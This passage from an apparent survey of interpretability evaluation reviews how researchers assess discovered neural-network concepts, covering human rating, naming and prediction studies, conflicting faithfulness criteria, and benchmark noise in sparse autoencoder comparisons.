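Entropy alone would be a bad measure of abstractness, because the control had the highest values and its latents made no sense. The two scores have to be read together. In the random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens were generally hard to describe, but the trained network also had some that fitted their descriptions. An average coherence score does not show this difference, because it counts a latent for one word and a latent for a general idea equally.

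Another reply is to add causal tests. An untrained network hasn't learned where Paris is, so it can't pass an editing test whatever its dictionary contains. But the test must measure an effect on something the network has learned to do. Removing the "Fest" latent from a random network would usually change its output too, and the latent might be counted as important if the test measured only the size of the change.

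Causal tests also don't establish whether the individual concept vectors are right, as the soft-frozen autoencoder's editing score shows. The editing test trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so an autoencoder may pass by combining many imprecise vectors, much as a flexible surrogate can extract a prediction from random concepts. Limiting the number of latents the mask may swap would make this harder.

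## What discovered concepts help people predict and understand

A dictionary can pass all the controls described so far and still be useless to people. Researchers test whether discovered concepts help people by giving them tasks that range from rating how clear a concept looks to finding a fault in the network. People can do well at any of these tasks without the explanation, so each task needs a comparison that isolates what the explanation added.

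| Task | What a good result shows | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating clarity | People believe they see one idea | Random groups, or concepts from another method, with their origin hidden |
| Naming a concept | People agree on what the idea is | Names written independently, checked against a known answer |
| Predicting the output | People can anticipate the network | No explanation, example images, heatmaps |
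| Finding a bias or failure | People can tell when the network relies on the wrong thing | The same three, plus a network without the fault |

Being able to name a unit doesn't show that people can predict when it responds, which is harder. People could find the feather unit from earlier very clear, name it "birds" and still wrongly predict that it won't respond to feather dusters.

### Ratings of clarity

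In *FaCT*, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. For each concept, they saw the ten images in which it was strongest. The researchers drew 100 concepts at random from a sparse autoencoder at an early layer of an image classifier and 100 from one at a late layer. For comparison, they added 60 single channels from the same kind of network. The volunteers rated the autoencoders' concepts much higher than the channels. Because the concepts were drawn at random, this result applies to the autoencoders' concepts as a whole, not just the best ones.

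The same study tested whether it helps to show where in each image the concept occurs. Every autoencoder concept had two versions, one with only the images and one with a second row highlighting the pixels responsible for the concept's score, and nobody rated both versions of the same concept. The highlights raised ratings for concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less on images alone, by about half a point for those from early layers. The biggest rises, of 2.5 to 3 points, were for patterns such as upward curves and plain backgrounds, which are hard to pick out from ten whole photographs.

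The half point probably overstates the benefit. Only about four people rated each version, so some concepts scored 2.5 or less because they happened to get strict raters. Four other people would tend to rate those concepts higher even without highlights. If μ is the average rating of all concepts, x the first rating of the selected ones and r the correlation between the ratings of two such groups of people, the expected second rating is

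μ + r(x − μ)

With invented values of μ = 3.5, x = 2 and r = 2/3, this is 2.5, which is half a point higher than x even if the highlights have no effect. Comparing the two versions over all 200 concepts would avoid the problem.

The ratings also seem to measure coherence, which can be scored without a human judge. *FaCT* used DINOv2, a separate vision model, to turn the highlighted region of each image into a vector, and scored each concept by how similar its vectors were. For late-layer concepts, this score correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. DINOv2 has no access to the classifier, so the volunteers were largely judging how much the highlighted regions looked alike, not whether they had understood anything about the classifier.

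Ratings can also depend on what else is on the screen. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts during training and bases its predictions on them alone. In a second stage of training, a language model summarises each concept and marks the words that fit the summary, and the classifier adjusts its concepts to match. The researchers compared ECO-Concept with ConceptSHAP, Cockatiel (an NMF method for text) and ProtoTEx, which explains predictions through typical training examples.

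In a comparison of ECO-Concept with other methods, 42 crowd workers rated every concept for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept had the highest ratings on all four. But the workers saw a summary written by a language model above the three strongest examples, and a fluent summary can make loosely related examples look clearer than they are. An intruder test, in which workers pick the one excerpt of four that doesn't belong, is less susceptible to this effect because it has a right answer. Workers found 70–90% of the intruders for ECO-Concept, depending on the dataset, and 35–85% for the other methods, compared with 25% expected from guessing. ECO-Concept led on all seven datasets, though only by 86.7% to 85.0% on a collection of real and fake news from Twitter.

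### What people put into a name

Naming asks more of people than rating, since they have to commit themselves to one reading of the examples. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) examined which features of the examples end up in the name. Thirty-three participants evaluated a simulated AI system that sorted photographs of people near railway tracks into "dangerous" and "not dangerous". The system appeared to justify each decision with a concept, in the form of five snippets from other photographs. There was no real network. Müller assembled the snippets by hand and so knew exactly what each group had in common. If the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, for example, the concept could be one of five kinds:

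- Precise: all five snippets showed people walking on the tracks.
- Generalisation: the people were all on the tracks but doing different things.
- Wrong action: the people were all on the tracks, but all of them were standing.
- Wrong relation: the people were all walking, but some of them were beside the tracks or heading away from them.
- Irrelevant: the people shared only a surface feature, such as blue jeans.

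Participants wrote a name for each concept. They mentioned where people stood in relation to the tracks in 94% of the names for precise concepts and 87% of the names for wrong relations, even though this position was the only thing that varied between the snippets for wrong relations. Only 35% of the names for wrong actions mentioned any action, although all five snippets showed the same one. When the snippets shared only a detail such as a piece of clothing, 42% of the names mentioned such a feature, and some participants just wrote "person" or "man".

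The names therefore reflected what mattered for the task at least as much as what the snippets had in common. Such names are a poor guide to what a network has learned, because the network may well rely on something people consider irrelevant. High agreement on a name can have the same cause, since people who are all thinking about danger will all write "person on the tracks", whichever pattern produced the group.

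Müller had also expected people to value generalisations. A concept whose examples all show people on the tracks, whatever they are doing there, suggests that the system has picked out what makes the scene dangerous. Participants rated how well the system had done its job from 0 to 100. Precise concepts averaged 62.8, wrong actions 56.6, generalisations 54.8, wrong relations 39.9 and irrelevant concepts 31.9. Participants gave much lower ratings for mistakes about the tracks, but their ratings did not differ significantly between a system that ignored the action and one that got it wrong.

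This is a problem for tests that reward coherence. The more abstract a concept is, the more its examples should differ, and people who look at five varied snippets may mistake a general concept for a sloppy match. Similarity scores like the one in *FaCT* would presumably also be higher for "walking on the tracks" than for "on the tracks". The participants' judgements may still have been reasonable, because they saw only one concept at a time. Five snippets can't show whether a system recognises actions but leaves them out of the concept or can't recognise them at all.

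Automatic naming avoids the effort of asking people, but the names can be misleading. *FaCT* used an existing tool that matches each concept to the English word with the most similar pattern of activity in another vision model. For a group of sports concepts, the best of the tool's top three suggestions included "balls" and "jerseys", which agreed with the researchers' reading. But it suggested "rugby" for a concept they read as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for one they read as limbs. In each case, the tool's name and the researchers' might both be defensible for the top images, but they would lead a user to different expectations about a photograph of a swimmer.

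### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, people predict what the network will output. This is a stronger test than rating or naming because the network supplies the right answer. A simple usefulness score is the ratio

U = accuracy with the explanation / accuracy without it

A value of 1 means the explanation made no difference. The baseline is essential because people can often predict a good classifier's output by classifying the input themselves. If a network is right about 95% of photographs of dogs and cats, someone who labels them all correctly will predict its output 95% of the time without knowing anything about the network. Example images are also an important comparison because they are easy to produce and may teach people just as much. A comparison with heatmaps tests whether showing what a concept is adds anything to showing which parts of the image the network used.

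Sun and colleagues ran such a test with 24 people on two datasets, beer reviews (positive or not) and news articles (four subjects). They chose these datasets because people did worst on them without explanations. Participants first classified 20 texts from each dataset unaided. They then received one method's explanation, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence, apparently out of 5. The table gives accuracy, then confidence.

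| Explanation | Beer reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% / 4.52 | 70.8% / 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% / 4.22 | 78.3% / 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% / 4.28 | 78.3% / 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% / 4.13 | 83.3% / 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% / 4.45 | 86.7% / 4.55 |

For ECO-Concept, U is 1.22 on both datasets, but the highest possible U is 1/0.808 = 1.24 for the beer reviews and 1.41 for the news. The explanation eliminated 91% of errors on the beer reviews and 54% on the news.

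Three people judged each text, so each accuracy with an explanation is based on about 60 answers. ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news, too small a difference to show which is better. The gains of ConceptSHAP on both datasets and of ProtoTEx on the news could also be due to chance. The larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but participants had the explanation only when reading each text for the second time, and nobody tested how much a second reading helps by itself.

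The baseline of 80.8% is better than it looks, because the researchers had picked texts on which the models were right 80–90% of the time. Even someone who classified every review correctly would have matched the model on only 16 to 18 of the 20. To do better, participants had to know when the model would be wrong. With ECO-Concept's explanations they evidently knew, since they answered about 59 of 60 questions correctly, including nearly all those about the model's mistakes.

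They may not have needed to understand the concepts to do this. The explanation included how far each concept had moved the decision towards one class or another, and ECO-Concept's class scores are weighted sums of its concept scores. A participant could therefore work out the output by adding up the contributions, without considering what the concepts meant. ProtoTEx's results suggest that something similar happened there. Workers found only half of the intruders in the beer concepts, when guessing would have found a quarter, yet participants with ProtoTEx's explanations predicted 95% of the outputs.

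A study could test this by keeping the contributions and replacing the concepts' examples with random ones. If accuracy stayed at 98%, the concepts would have added nothing. A study could also have people learn from the explanations of some inputs and then predict the outputs for new inputs, without any contributions to add up.

### Predictions for altered images

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) used new inputs in *Beyond Attribution*. Their framework, UnCLE, adapts existing explanation methods to work with objects or topics instead of patches of pixels or single words. Its image concepts come from a general-purpose segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, not from the activations of the network under study. The results therefore concern how to present an explanation, whatever the source of its concepts.

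The participants were 18 graduate students who had experience with machine learning but no expertise in explaining it. They saw a photograph, the class that an image classifier had assigned to it and one of two explanations. The older method, EAC, gave each object a positive or negative score. UnCLE gave a rule, for example that the classifier will assign the class "space shuttle" as long as the highlighted area remains. The students then looked at five altered versions of the photograph and predicted whether the classifier would still assign the same class to each. In a second task, UnCLE's rule described changes that would alter the class, and the students predicted whether it would change.

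Students could answer "no" either because they expected a different outcome or because they couldn't tell, so Liu and colleagues counted how often students said "yes" and how many of those answers were correct.

| Task and explanation | Answered "yes" | Correct when "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, object scores | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Same class, rule | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Different class, object scores | 29.3% | 82.8% |
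| Different class, rule | 36.1% | 97.0% |

Each task produced 900 answers. If these were split equally between the two explanations and were all independent, the difference of 8.1 percentage points in the first task would be about two standard errors, and the difference of 14.2 points in the second would be about four. But the answers aren't independent, because they come from 18 people and ten photographs per task. The first result is therefore weak and the second fairly convincing.

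Neither result shows that an explanation is better than none, because nobody made predictions without one. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the classifier kept its answer. If it kept its answer for 70% of the altered images, a student who always said "yes" would have been right 70% of the time, nearly as often as students who had the rule. The comparison between the two formats is still valid, because students with either explanation saw the same images.

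The choice of participants also limits what the study can show about whether explanations help. Before the study, the researchers showed candidates a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those whose predictions followed it. This ensured that students used the explanation instead of their own judgement, but people outside a study may ignore an explanation that contradicts what they already think. The study therefore measures how well people can apply each format when they follow the explanation. A rule has an advantage over scores in such a test because it specifies when the output will stay the same, while a user who has only scores must guess how many points can be lost before the classifier changes its answer.

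### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Explanations that list concepts can be long. Ramaswamy and colleagues show one for a scene classifier's prediction "bedroom" that adds up 37 weighted concepts. A bed adds 4.2 points, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the list also includes sconces, ottomans and telephones. To find out how many concepts people can handle, the researchers gave each of 125 crowd workers either an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or one with ten example images per class and no concepts.

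This study also used labelled concepts, and the researchers say they tested a form of explanation, a weighted sum of concepts, rather than any particular method. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can use discovered concepts, which they would have to recognise from examples instead of words.

Workers in the concept groups ticked which of the listed concepts were present in each of ten photographs. As they ticked, the interface added up the weights for four possible classes. The workers then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The published accuracy for these groups is based on the class with the highest total, not on the workers' final choices.

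| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. But the concept groups were barely more accurate than the group with example images, although they spent up to four times as long on each photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage, but the data are also compatible with a moderate one. Accuracy varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points in the group with 8 concepts and 30 in the group with examples. If each group had about 31 workers and these figures describe differences between workers, the true effect of showing 8 concepts instead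 of examples could be anywhere from a 9-point loss in accuracy to an 18-point gain.

The workers' errors came from misjudging which concepts were in the photographs. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's actual class when every concept is ticked correctly, so a worker who did this would have scored 100%. The interface did the arithmetic, so workers could not make mistakes there, but in practice users would have to do it themselves.

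The recognition figures count only concepts that were in the photograph. A worker who ticked every box would score 100%, but the totals would be meaningless. The fall from 72% to 57% may therefore reflect only some of the errors workers made with longer lists. Prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, perhaps because the extra concepts had small weights.

The choice of concepts is part of the difficulty. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect the labelled concepts from a network's activations, and found that most were harder to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. On a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100%, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In one explanation, the five most important concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect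 than a bathroom. A network is unlikely to identify a bathroom from parts that are harder to detect. Discovered concepts have an advantage here because the search finds them in the activations.

In the last part of the study, the workers saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts identified the model's output correctly, and chose the length they would prefer. A third chose 16, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend staying below 32 concepts, but the workers' preferences support this limit more than their performance does. They did not predict outputs with 64 concepts, and they were as accurate with 8 concepts as with 32, in well under half the time. The case for a much shorter list is therefore at least as strong.

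The dictionaries from earlier sections far exceed all of these limits. A sparse autoencoder with 64 active latents per token gives a user 64 candidate concepts for a single word. The important number for a user is how many of them are needed to account for one output. *FaCT* reports that covering 80% of the positive contributions to a class score takes far fewer concepts than are active in the image. An explanation limited to those concepts is shorter, but it leaves out everything that counted against the class, which was most of the list in the bedroom example.

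### Finding a fault

People who ask for an explanation often suspect that something is wrong. Some studies therefore measure whether concepts help people identify the features a model relies on or detect its biases. Müller's overview of the field lists 2022 work by Colin and colleagues among these studies.

Testing whether concepts help people find a network's faults requires one network with a known fault and one without it. Researchers can plant the fault, for example by training a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves stand in snow. Suppose that 80 of 100 people who see concepts from the biased network say that it relies on the background, but 60 of 100 who see concepts from the sound network say the same. The concepts have then helped much less than the first result alone would suggest, because many of these people would have said this about any network. A comparison with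 heatmaps matters more here than elsewhere, because a heatmap can already show that the network used the snow. Concepts therefore need to help people find faults that a location doesn't reveal, such as reliance on a colour or a texture.

Müller's railway study comes close to this design. When participants agreed with the system that a scene was dangerous, they gave it 90.8 points on average if the concept was precise and 44.3 if it was irrelevant. When they agreed that a scene was not dangerous, the averages were 86.5 and 50.5. So participants marked down a system that was right for the wrong reason, which they could not have done from the decision alone. But most of the names they gave to irrelevant concepts didn't mention a surface feature. They could see that a concept had nothing to do with danger without working out that it was about jeans. This may be enough to decide whether to trust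 a system, but an engineer who has to repair it needs to know what the concept is about.

The decision itself also influenced these ratings. When participants disagreed with the system's verdict of "dangerous", they rated the system at only 40.7 points even with a precise concept, lower than they rated it with an irrelevant concept when they agreed. This wasn't a mistake, because the instructions let them weigh the decision and the concept as they liked. But it means that ratings of a system, or of trust in it, can't be used to measure the explanation unless the decisions are the same in every condition.

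The faults in Müller's study were also easier to spot than real ones. Someone had chosen each group of snippets to illustrate a single error. In a real dictionary, a concept can mix several things, and a fault may involve only a few of the thousands of concepts.

Published examples of concepts that explain a real mistake, like CRAFT's astronaut that the network mistook for a shovel, usually come from the researchers. *FaCT* describes a network that mistook a basketball game for volleyball. Four concepts, which the researchers interpreted as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs, had contributed to both class scores, while others had contributed to only one. The shared concepts plausibly explain the confusion, and a heatmap of the players would not have provided this explanation. But we can't tell from this example whether a user would have reached the same explanation, or how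 many other mistakes the researchers looked at that had no such clear explanation. The 38 volunteers rated concepts but didn't try to diagnose errors.

### Feeling sure and being right

People's confidence does not reliably show whether an explanation helped them. In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants were most confident about the beer reviews without an explanation, though they were right only 81% of the time. With Cockatiel's explanations, they were right 97% of the time but least confident. The researchers conclude that ECO-Concept increases users' trust, but on the beer reviews confidence also fell slightly with its explanations, from 4.52 to 4.45. People without an explanation may have felt sure because they were judging the review, which is easy, rather than the model.

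People's preferences are also a weak guide to how much an explanation helps them. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble the way people reason. In their own experiment, people given concepts did barely better than those given examples. A developer who chose a format by asking users what they liked would pick concepts, and the users might work more slowly with little or no gain in accuracy.

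So far, the clearest gains in prediction come from tasks in which the explanation nearly states the answer, either as contributions that add up to the output or as a rule that gives it. Most of the benefit disappeared when people had to recognise the concepts for themselves in a new photograph. The tasks, people and materials also differed, so this contrast isn't proof, but it is consistent with people going wrong when they try to recognise a concept in a new input. Clarity ratings don't test that step, because raters see only images that the algorithm has already sorted.

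The results may also depend on who took part. All of these tasks were done by crowd workers, students and volunteers with no stake in the model's behaviour. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that expertise would make little difference to recognising objects in photographs, but that people who debug models may accept longer explanations to gain accuracy. Their study also offered only four of the classifier's 365 scene classes in each question, and someone who can predict the network's choice among four classes may be unable to do so among 365.

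Specialists would raise a different problem, because they may disagree with each other. Müller cites earlier work in which experienced train drivers disagreed widely about whether a scene was dangerous and why. In such a field, two experts could see the same concept and the same correct prediction, and one could conclude that the network had understood the situation while the other reported a fault.

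## Where the measures disagree

Measures of discovered concepts disagree in two ways. Two measures of the same property may rank the same concepts differently, as human and automatic coherence scores did for topic models. In that case, at least one measure is wrong, or the property is too loosely defined to have a single ranking. Measures of different properties can also disagree, as when a coherent concept rarely reappears in another run. Both measures can then be right, but their disagreement is a problem for anyone who uses one property as a stand-in for the other.

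### Harsh words and mild complaints

Yeh and colleagues measured the importance of the four film-review concepts in two ways. They computed ConceptSHAP, and they also collected the 500 ten-word passages closest to each concept vector and appended five of them, chosen at random, to every test review. Without these additions, the network's average score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

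| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Score after appending | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | movies, like, love | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The order of the concepts is 1, 4, 2, 3 by the size of the change and 2, 1, 3, 4 by ConceptSHAP. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is exactly 0.

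Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose 50 of 100 reviews are negative. Of these, 10 contain only harsh words, 30 contain only mild complaints, and 10 contain both. The positive reviews contain neither. The network starts with a logit of 0.5, subtracts 4 for harsh words and 1 for mild complaints, and predicts "negative" if the result is below zero. It classifies every review correctly.

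Someone who knows only which reviews contain harsh words can classify 70 of the 100 correctly. Someone who knows only which contain mild complaints can classify 90, and someone who knows both can classify all 100. The completeness scores are therefore 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and the ConceptSHAP values are 0.3 for harsh words and 0.7 for mild complaints. But adding harsh words to a positive review lowers its probability of being positive from 0.62 to 0.03, while adding a mild complaint lowers it only to 0.38.

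Appending phrases to a review measures how much adding a concept changes the network's score. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps recover the classification of existing reviews, so it also depends on how common the concept is and how much of the same information the other concepts provide. The changes in score are therefore more useful for finding a phrase that could reverse a verdict, and ConceptSHAP for finding a short list of concepts that accounts for most verdicts.

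The actual data are weaker than the invented example. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.069 less than they should, and concepts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.026, so estimation error could have reversed their order. The contrast between concepts 2 and 4 is clearer, because they changed the score by similar amounts but one has twice the ConceptSHAP value of the other. The appending experiment also lacks a control. Five passages add about 50 words, and nobody measured how adding 50 words from random reviews would change the score.

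### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements are to be expected, because the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation has to get right. They study explanations that score or select input features, such as words or pixels, but several of their criteria have counterparts for concepts. They rebuild eight published criteria from the same three parts:

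- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the test runs the model
- the assessment, meaning the response that counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the test combines the results, usually by averaging

Two of the eight criteria check whether the explanation's importance scores match the changes in output, as C-μFidelity does for concepts. Three, like C-Deletion, check whether removing or disturbing the most important features changes the output. The other three check whether those features are enough to keep the output high, as C-Insertion does, or whether the output stays the same when the other features change.

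Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that these criteria can conflict. A model's score is 20 when four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign a number to every feature, and the two features with the highest numbers count as selected. The error in the table is the average squared difference between an explanation's numbers and the actual drops in score. The last two columns show how far the score falls when only the selected features remain and when only those features are removed.

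| Numbers assigned | Features selected | Error (low is good) | Drop when only these remain (low is good) | Drop when these are missing (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion, and measurement error cannot account for this. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly describe the effect of removing each feature on its own, yet features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, because a feature's contribution depends on which others are present.

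Shanklin and colleagues conclude that we can't judge whether an explanation is accurate until we know how to read it. An explanation that lists two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They think we must choose between these readings based on what the explanation is for.

The example supports this well for the criteria it covers. However, Shanklin and colleagues include only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, which is partly why all eight share one standard of accuracy. They mention a rival standard, which asks whether the model's internal computation runs through the explanation, but none of the eight uses it. This standard matters for discovered concepts because the end-to-end autoencoders of Braun and colleagues kept the network's output close to normal while moving the activations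 in later layers far from their normal values. People with the same purpose could accept different standards and so disagree about whether such a dictionary is faithful.

Completeness doesn't fit the scheme either, because it involves training a map and comparing the result with the correct labels. The disagreement on the film reviews has a similar explanation, since the two measures assess different things, but the formal analysis doesn't cover it.

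Measures also disagree because some are faulty. In the benchmark for SURF, ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best with random concept vectors, which would be the wrong result for any purpose. Other measures disagree because they measure different things, so researchers need tests with known answers to tell the two causes apart. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the distinction can be unclear. For example, the choice of what replaces a removed feature may depend on the purpose in one setting and cause error in another.

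### Sparse dictionaries with gaps in their concepts

Most designers of sparse autoencoders try to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* whether this also improves other properties. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared them on eight measures, including the share of the loss recovered, scores for descriptions, sparse probing, editing facts and removing knowledge of biology from a language model.

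Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at commonly used levels of sparsity. Their advantage grew as the dictionary got larger.

One cause of the conflict is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the activation for a pig is m + p, where m is the direction for mammals and p is the direction for what is specific to pigs. A dictionary with the vectors m and p needs two active latents to represent a pig, while one with the vectors m and m + p needs only one and reconstructs the activation just as well. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs.

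The gaps in what a latent covers can be hard to predict. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. People who look at its strongest examples would not notice the misses. Because the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary has to work without the rest, its "mammal" latent presumably has to activate on pigs too.

The measures still disagree when autoencoders are trained to optimise the network's output instead of the reconstruction. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained end-to-end had a similar cross-entropy loss to other autoencoders but did notably worse on four SAEBench measures: fact editing, feature absorption, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Training directly for a measure makes a good result on it weaker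 evidence of anything else.

These findings need some correction because Chanin later advised against using two of the measures, TPP and SCR. They account for two of Matryoshka's five wins and two of the four poor results for end-to-end training. The results on absorption and fact editing are unaffected in both cases, as is Matryoshka's lead in sparse probing, so the general point still holds, but with less support than it had in 2025.

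### When the baseline improves

Even the best dictionary can be no better than a method that doesn't use one. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several tasks in their benchmark. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined one such task in detail in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 datasets to train classifiers that detect things like whether a headline had been on the front page. Some classifiers received a language model's activation, and others received the scores of 16 or 128 latents selected from the sparse autoencoder.

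To imitate a practitioner, the researchers trained several kinds of classifier, chose the one that did best on validation data and recorded its test result. They then repeated this with latent-based classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Adding latents did not improve average performance when data were scarce or the classes were uneven. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on the activations, latent-based classifiers did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

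The apparent value of the latents depended on what the other classifiers were allowed to use:

| Latent-based classifier | Classifiers without latents | Datasets on which latents won |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | Read the last token | 2.2% |
| Combines all tokens | Read the last token | 19.6% |
| Reads the last token or combines all | Read the last token or combine all | 8.7% |

A study that stopped at the second row would have reported a ninefold gain, but more than half of that gain disappeared when both sides could use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may also explain the small advantage for latents that Bricken and colleagues reported earlier, though Kantamneni's team couldn't examine the single dataset used in that report.

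The study also shows that a latent with a clear meaning can be of limited use. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the English phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Testing the description only on English text would have missed this limitation.

The results of Kantamneni and colleagues appear to conflict with SAEBench, but both may be correct for the number of latents each study used. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from newer types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, even though they used autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and mainly compared classifiers with 16 latents. Karvonen and colleagues focused on single latents from dictionaries of about 65,000, where differences between types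 were clearer. A classifier with 16 latents can combine the "mammal" latent with the "pig" latent to compensate for absorption.

Kantamneni and colleagues also regard probing as a proxy for usefulness. Even a perfect dictionary might offer little advantage in probing, because a linear classifier with enough examples can learn a direction without one. Their results show that latents are rarely needed for probing, which doesn't mean that the latents misrepresent the model.

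### Differences too small to measure

Some disagreements between measures are only noise. If the errors of two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

In van der Ben and colleagues' tests on Pythia, scores for single latents had a reliability across new draws of excerpts of 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. Even if detection and fuzzing measured exactly the same thing, their rankings of the latents from separate draws would have a correlation of only √(0.18 × 0.35) ≈ 0.25.

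Chanin found similar trouble with the ranking of whole dictionaries. He ran each SAEBench measure five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. Two dictionaries scored once each have to differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five results before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, but only 0.004 for a version that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. For TPP with 50 latents, it was 0.083, nearly as large as the dictionary's score of 0.094.

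Chanin then compared the measures' rankings of four very different autoencoders, and their rankings of four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the different autoencoders and 0.08 for the similar ones. Noise probably explains part of this drop, because it obscures small differences more easily, though Chanin had already excluded the noisiest measures. Both averages are also rough because each group had only four autoencoders.

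When every Matryoshka variant was trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. Two research groups that trained each variant only once could publish opposite conclusions without having found any real difference.

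With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR gave lower scores as training went on, as if training made a dictionary worse. Averaging more runs would make these scores more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

### Stable latents and interpretable latents

Stability and coherence are different properties, but if they were correlated, stability could be used to estimate coherence without a judge. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested whether they are correlated in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The autoencoder's 2,048 latents activate on particular positions in a protein's chain of amino acids.

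A latent's stability was its average cosine similarity with the latents matched to it one-to-one in two dictionaries trained from other seeds. In an intruder test of coherence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to pick the odd one out of five stretches of protein, with some amino acids marked. A latent passed if Claude found the intruder in at least half of that latent's trials.

Stable latents were more often interpretable than other latents, but only in the researchers' sample of less active latents. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents, matched for how often they activated, and found no difference. Matching had left them with frequently active latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable, so this comparison could show little difference. They then sampled less active latents, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and judged 141 of them. They judged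 9 of the 17 stable latents interpretable (53%), compared with 8 of the other 124 (6.5%).

Jedryszek and Crook say they chose this range knowing where stability seemed to help. Their evidence came from a separate check of 12,204 latents in 21 layers against labelled concepts, such as helices and binding sites. Stable latents were 1.47 times as likely as latents in general to match a concept. The factor was 1.72 between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activity in each layer, and about 1 in the most active fifth. The link is probably real for less active latents, but the gap between 53% and 6.5% exaggerates how useful stability would be in an arbitrary sample.

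The type of concept explains much of the link between stability and how well latents match concepts. Another comparison used the best latent for each labelled concept in each layer, this time including single amino acids. Across all these latents, stability had a correlation of 0.51 with how well they matched their concepts, but within each type of concept the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Latents for single amino acids produced most of the overall correlation because they were both the best matches and the most stable.

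Claude relied heavily on amino acids too. A rule based only on which amino acids were marked found 36.3% of intruders, compared with Claude's 34.3%. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common marked amino acid as the other stretches, Claude's accuracy fell to 15%, no better than guessing. An even simpler measure than stability is the share of a latent's active positions that have its most common amino acid. Selecting latents with a share of at least one half gave 25 candidates, including 14 of the 17 that passed. The researchers thought of this measure after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new latents.

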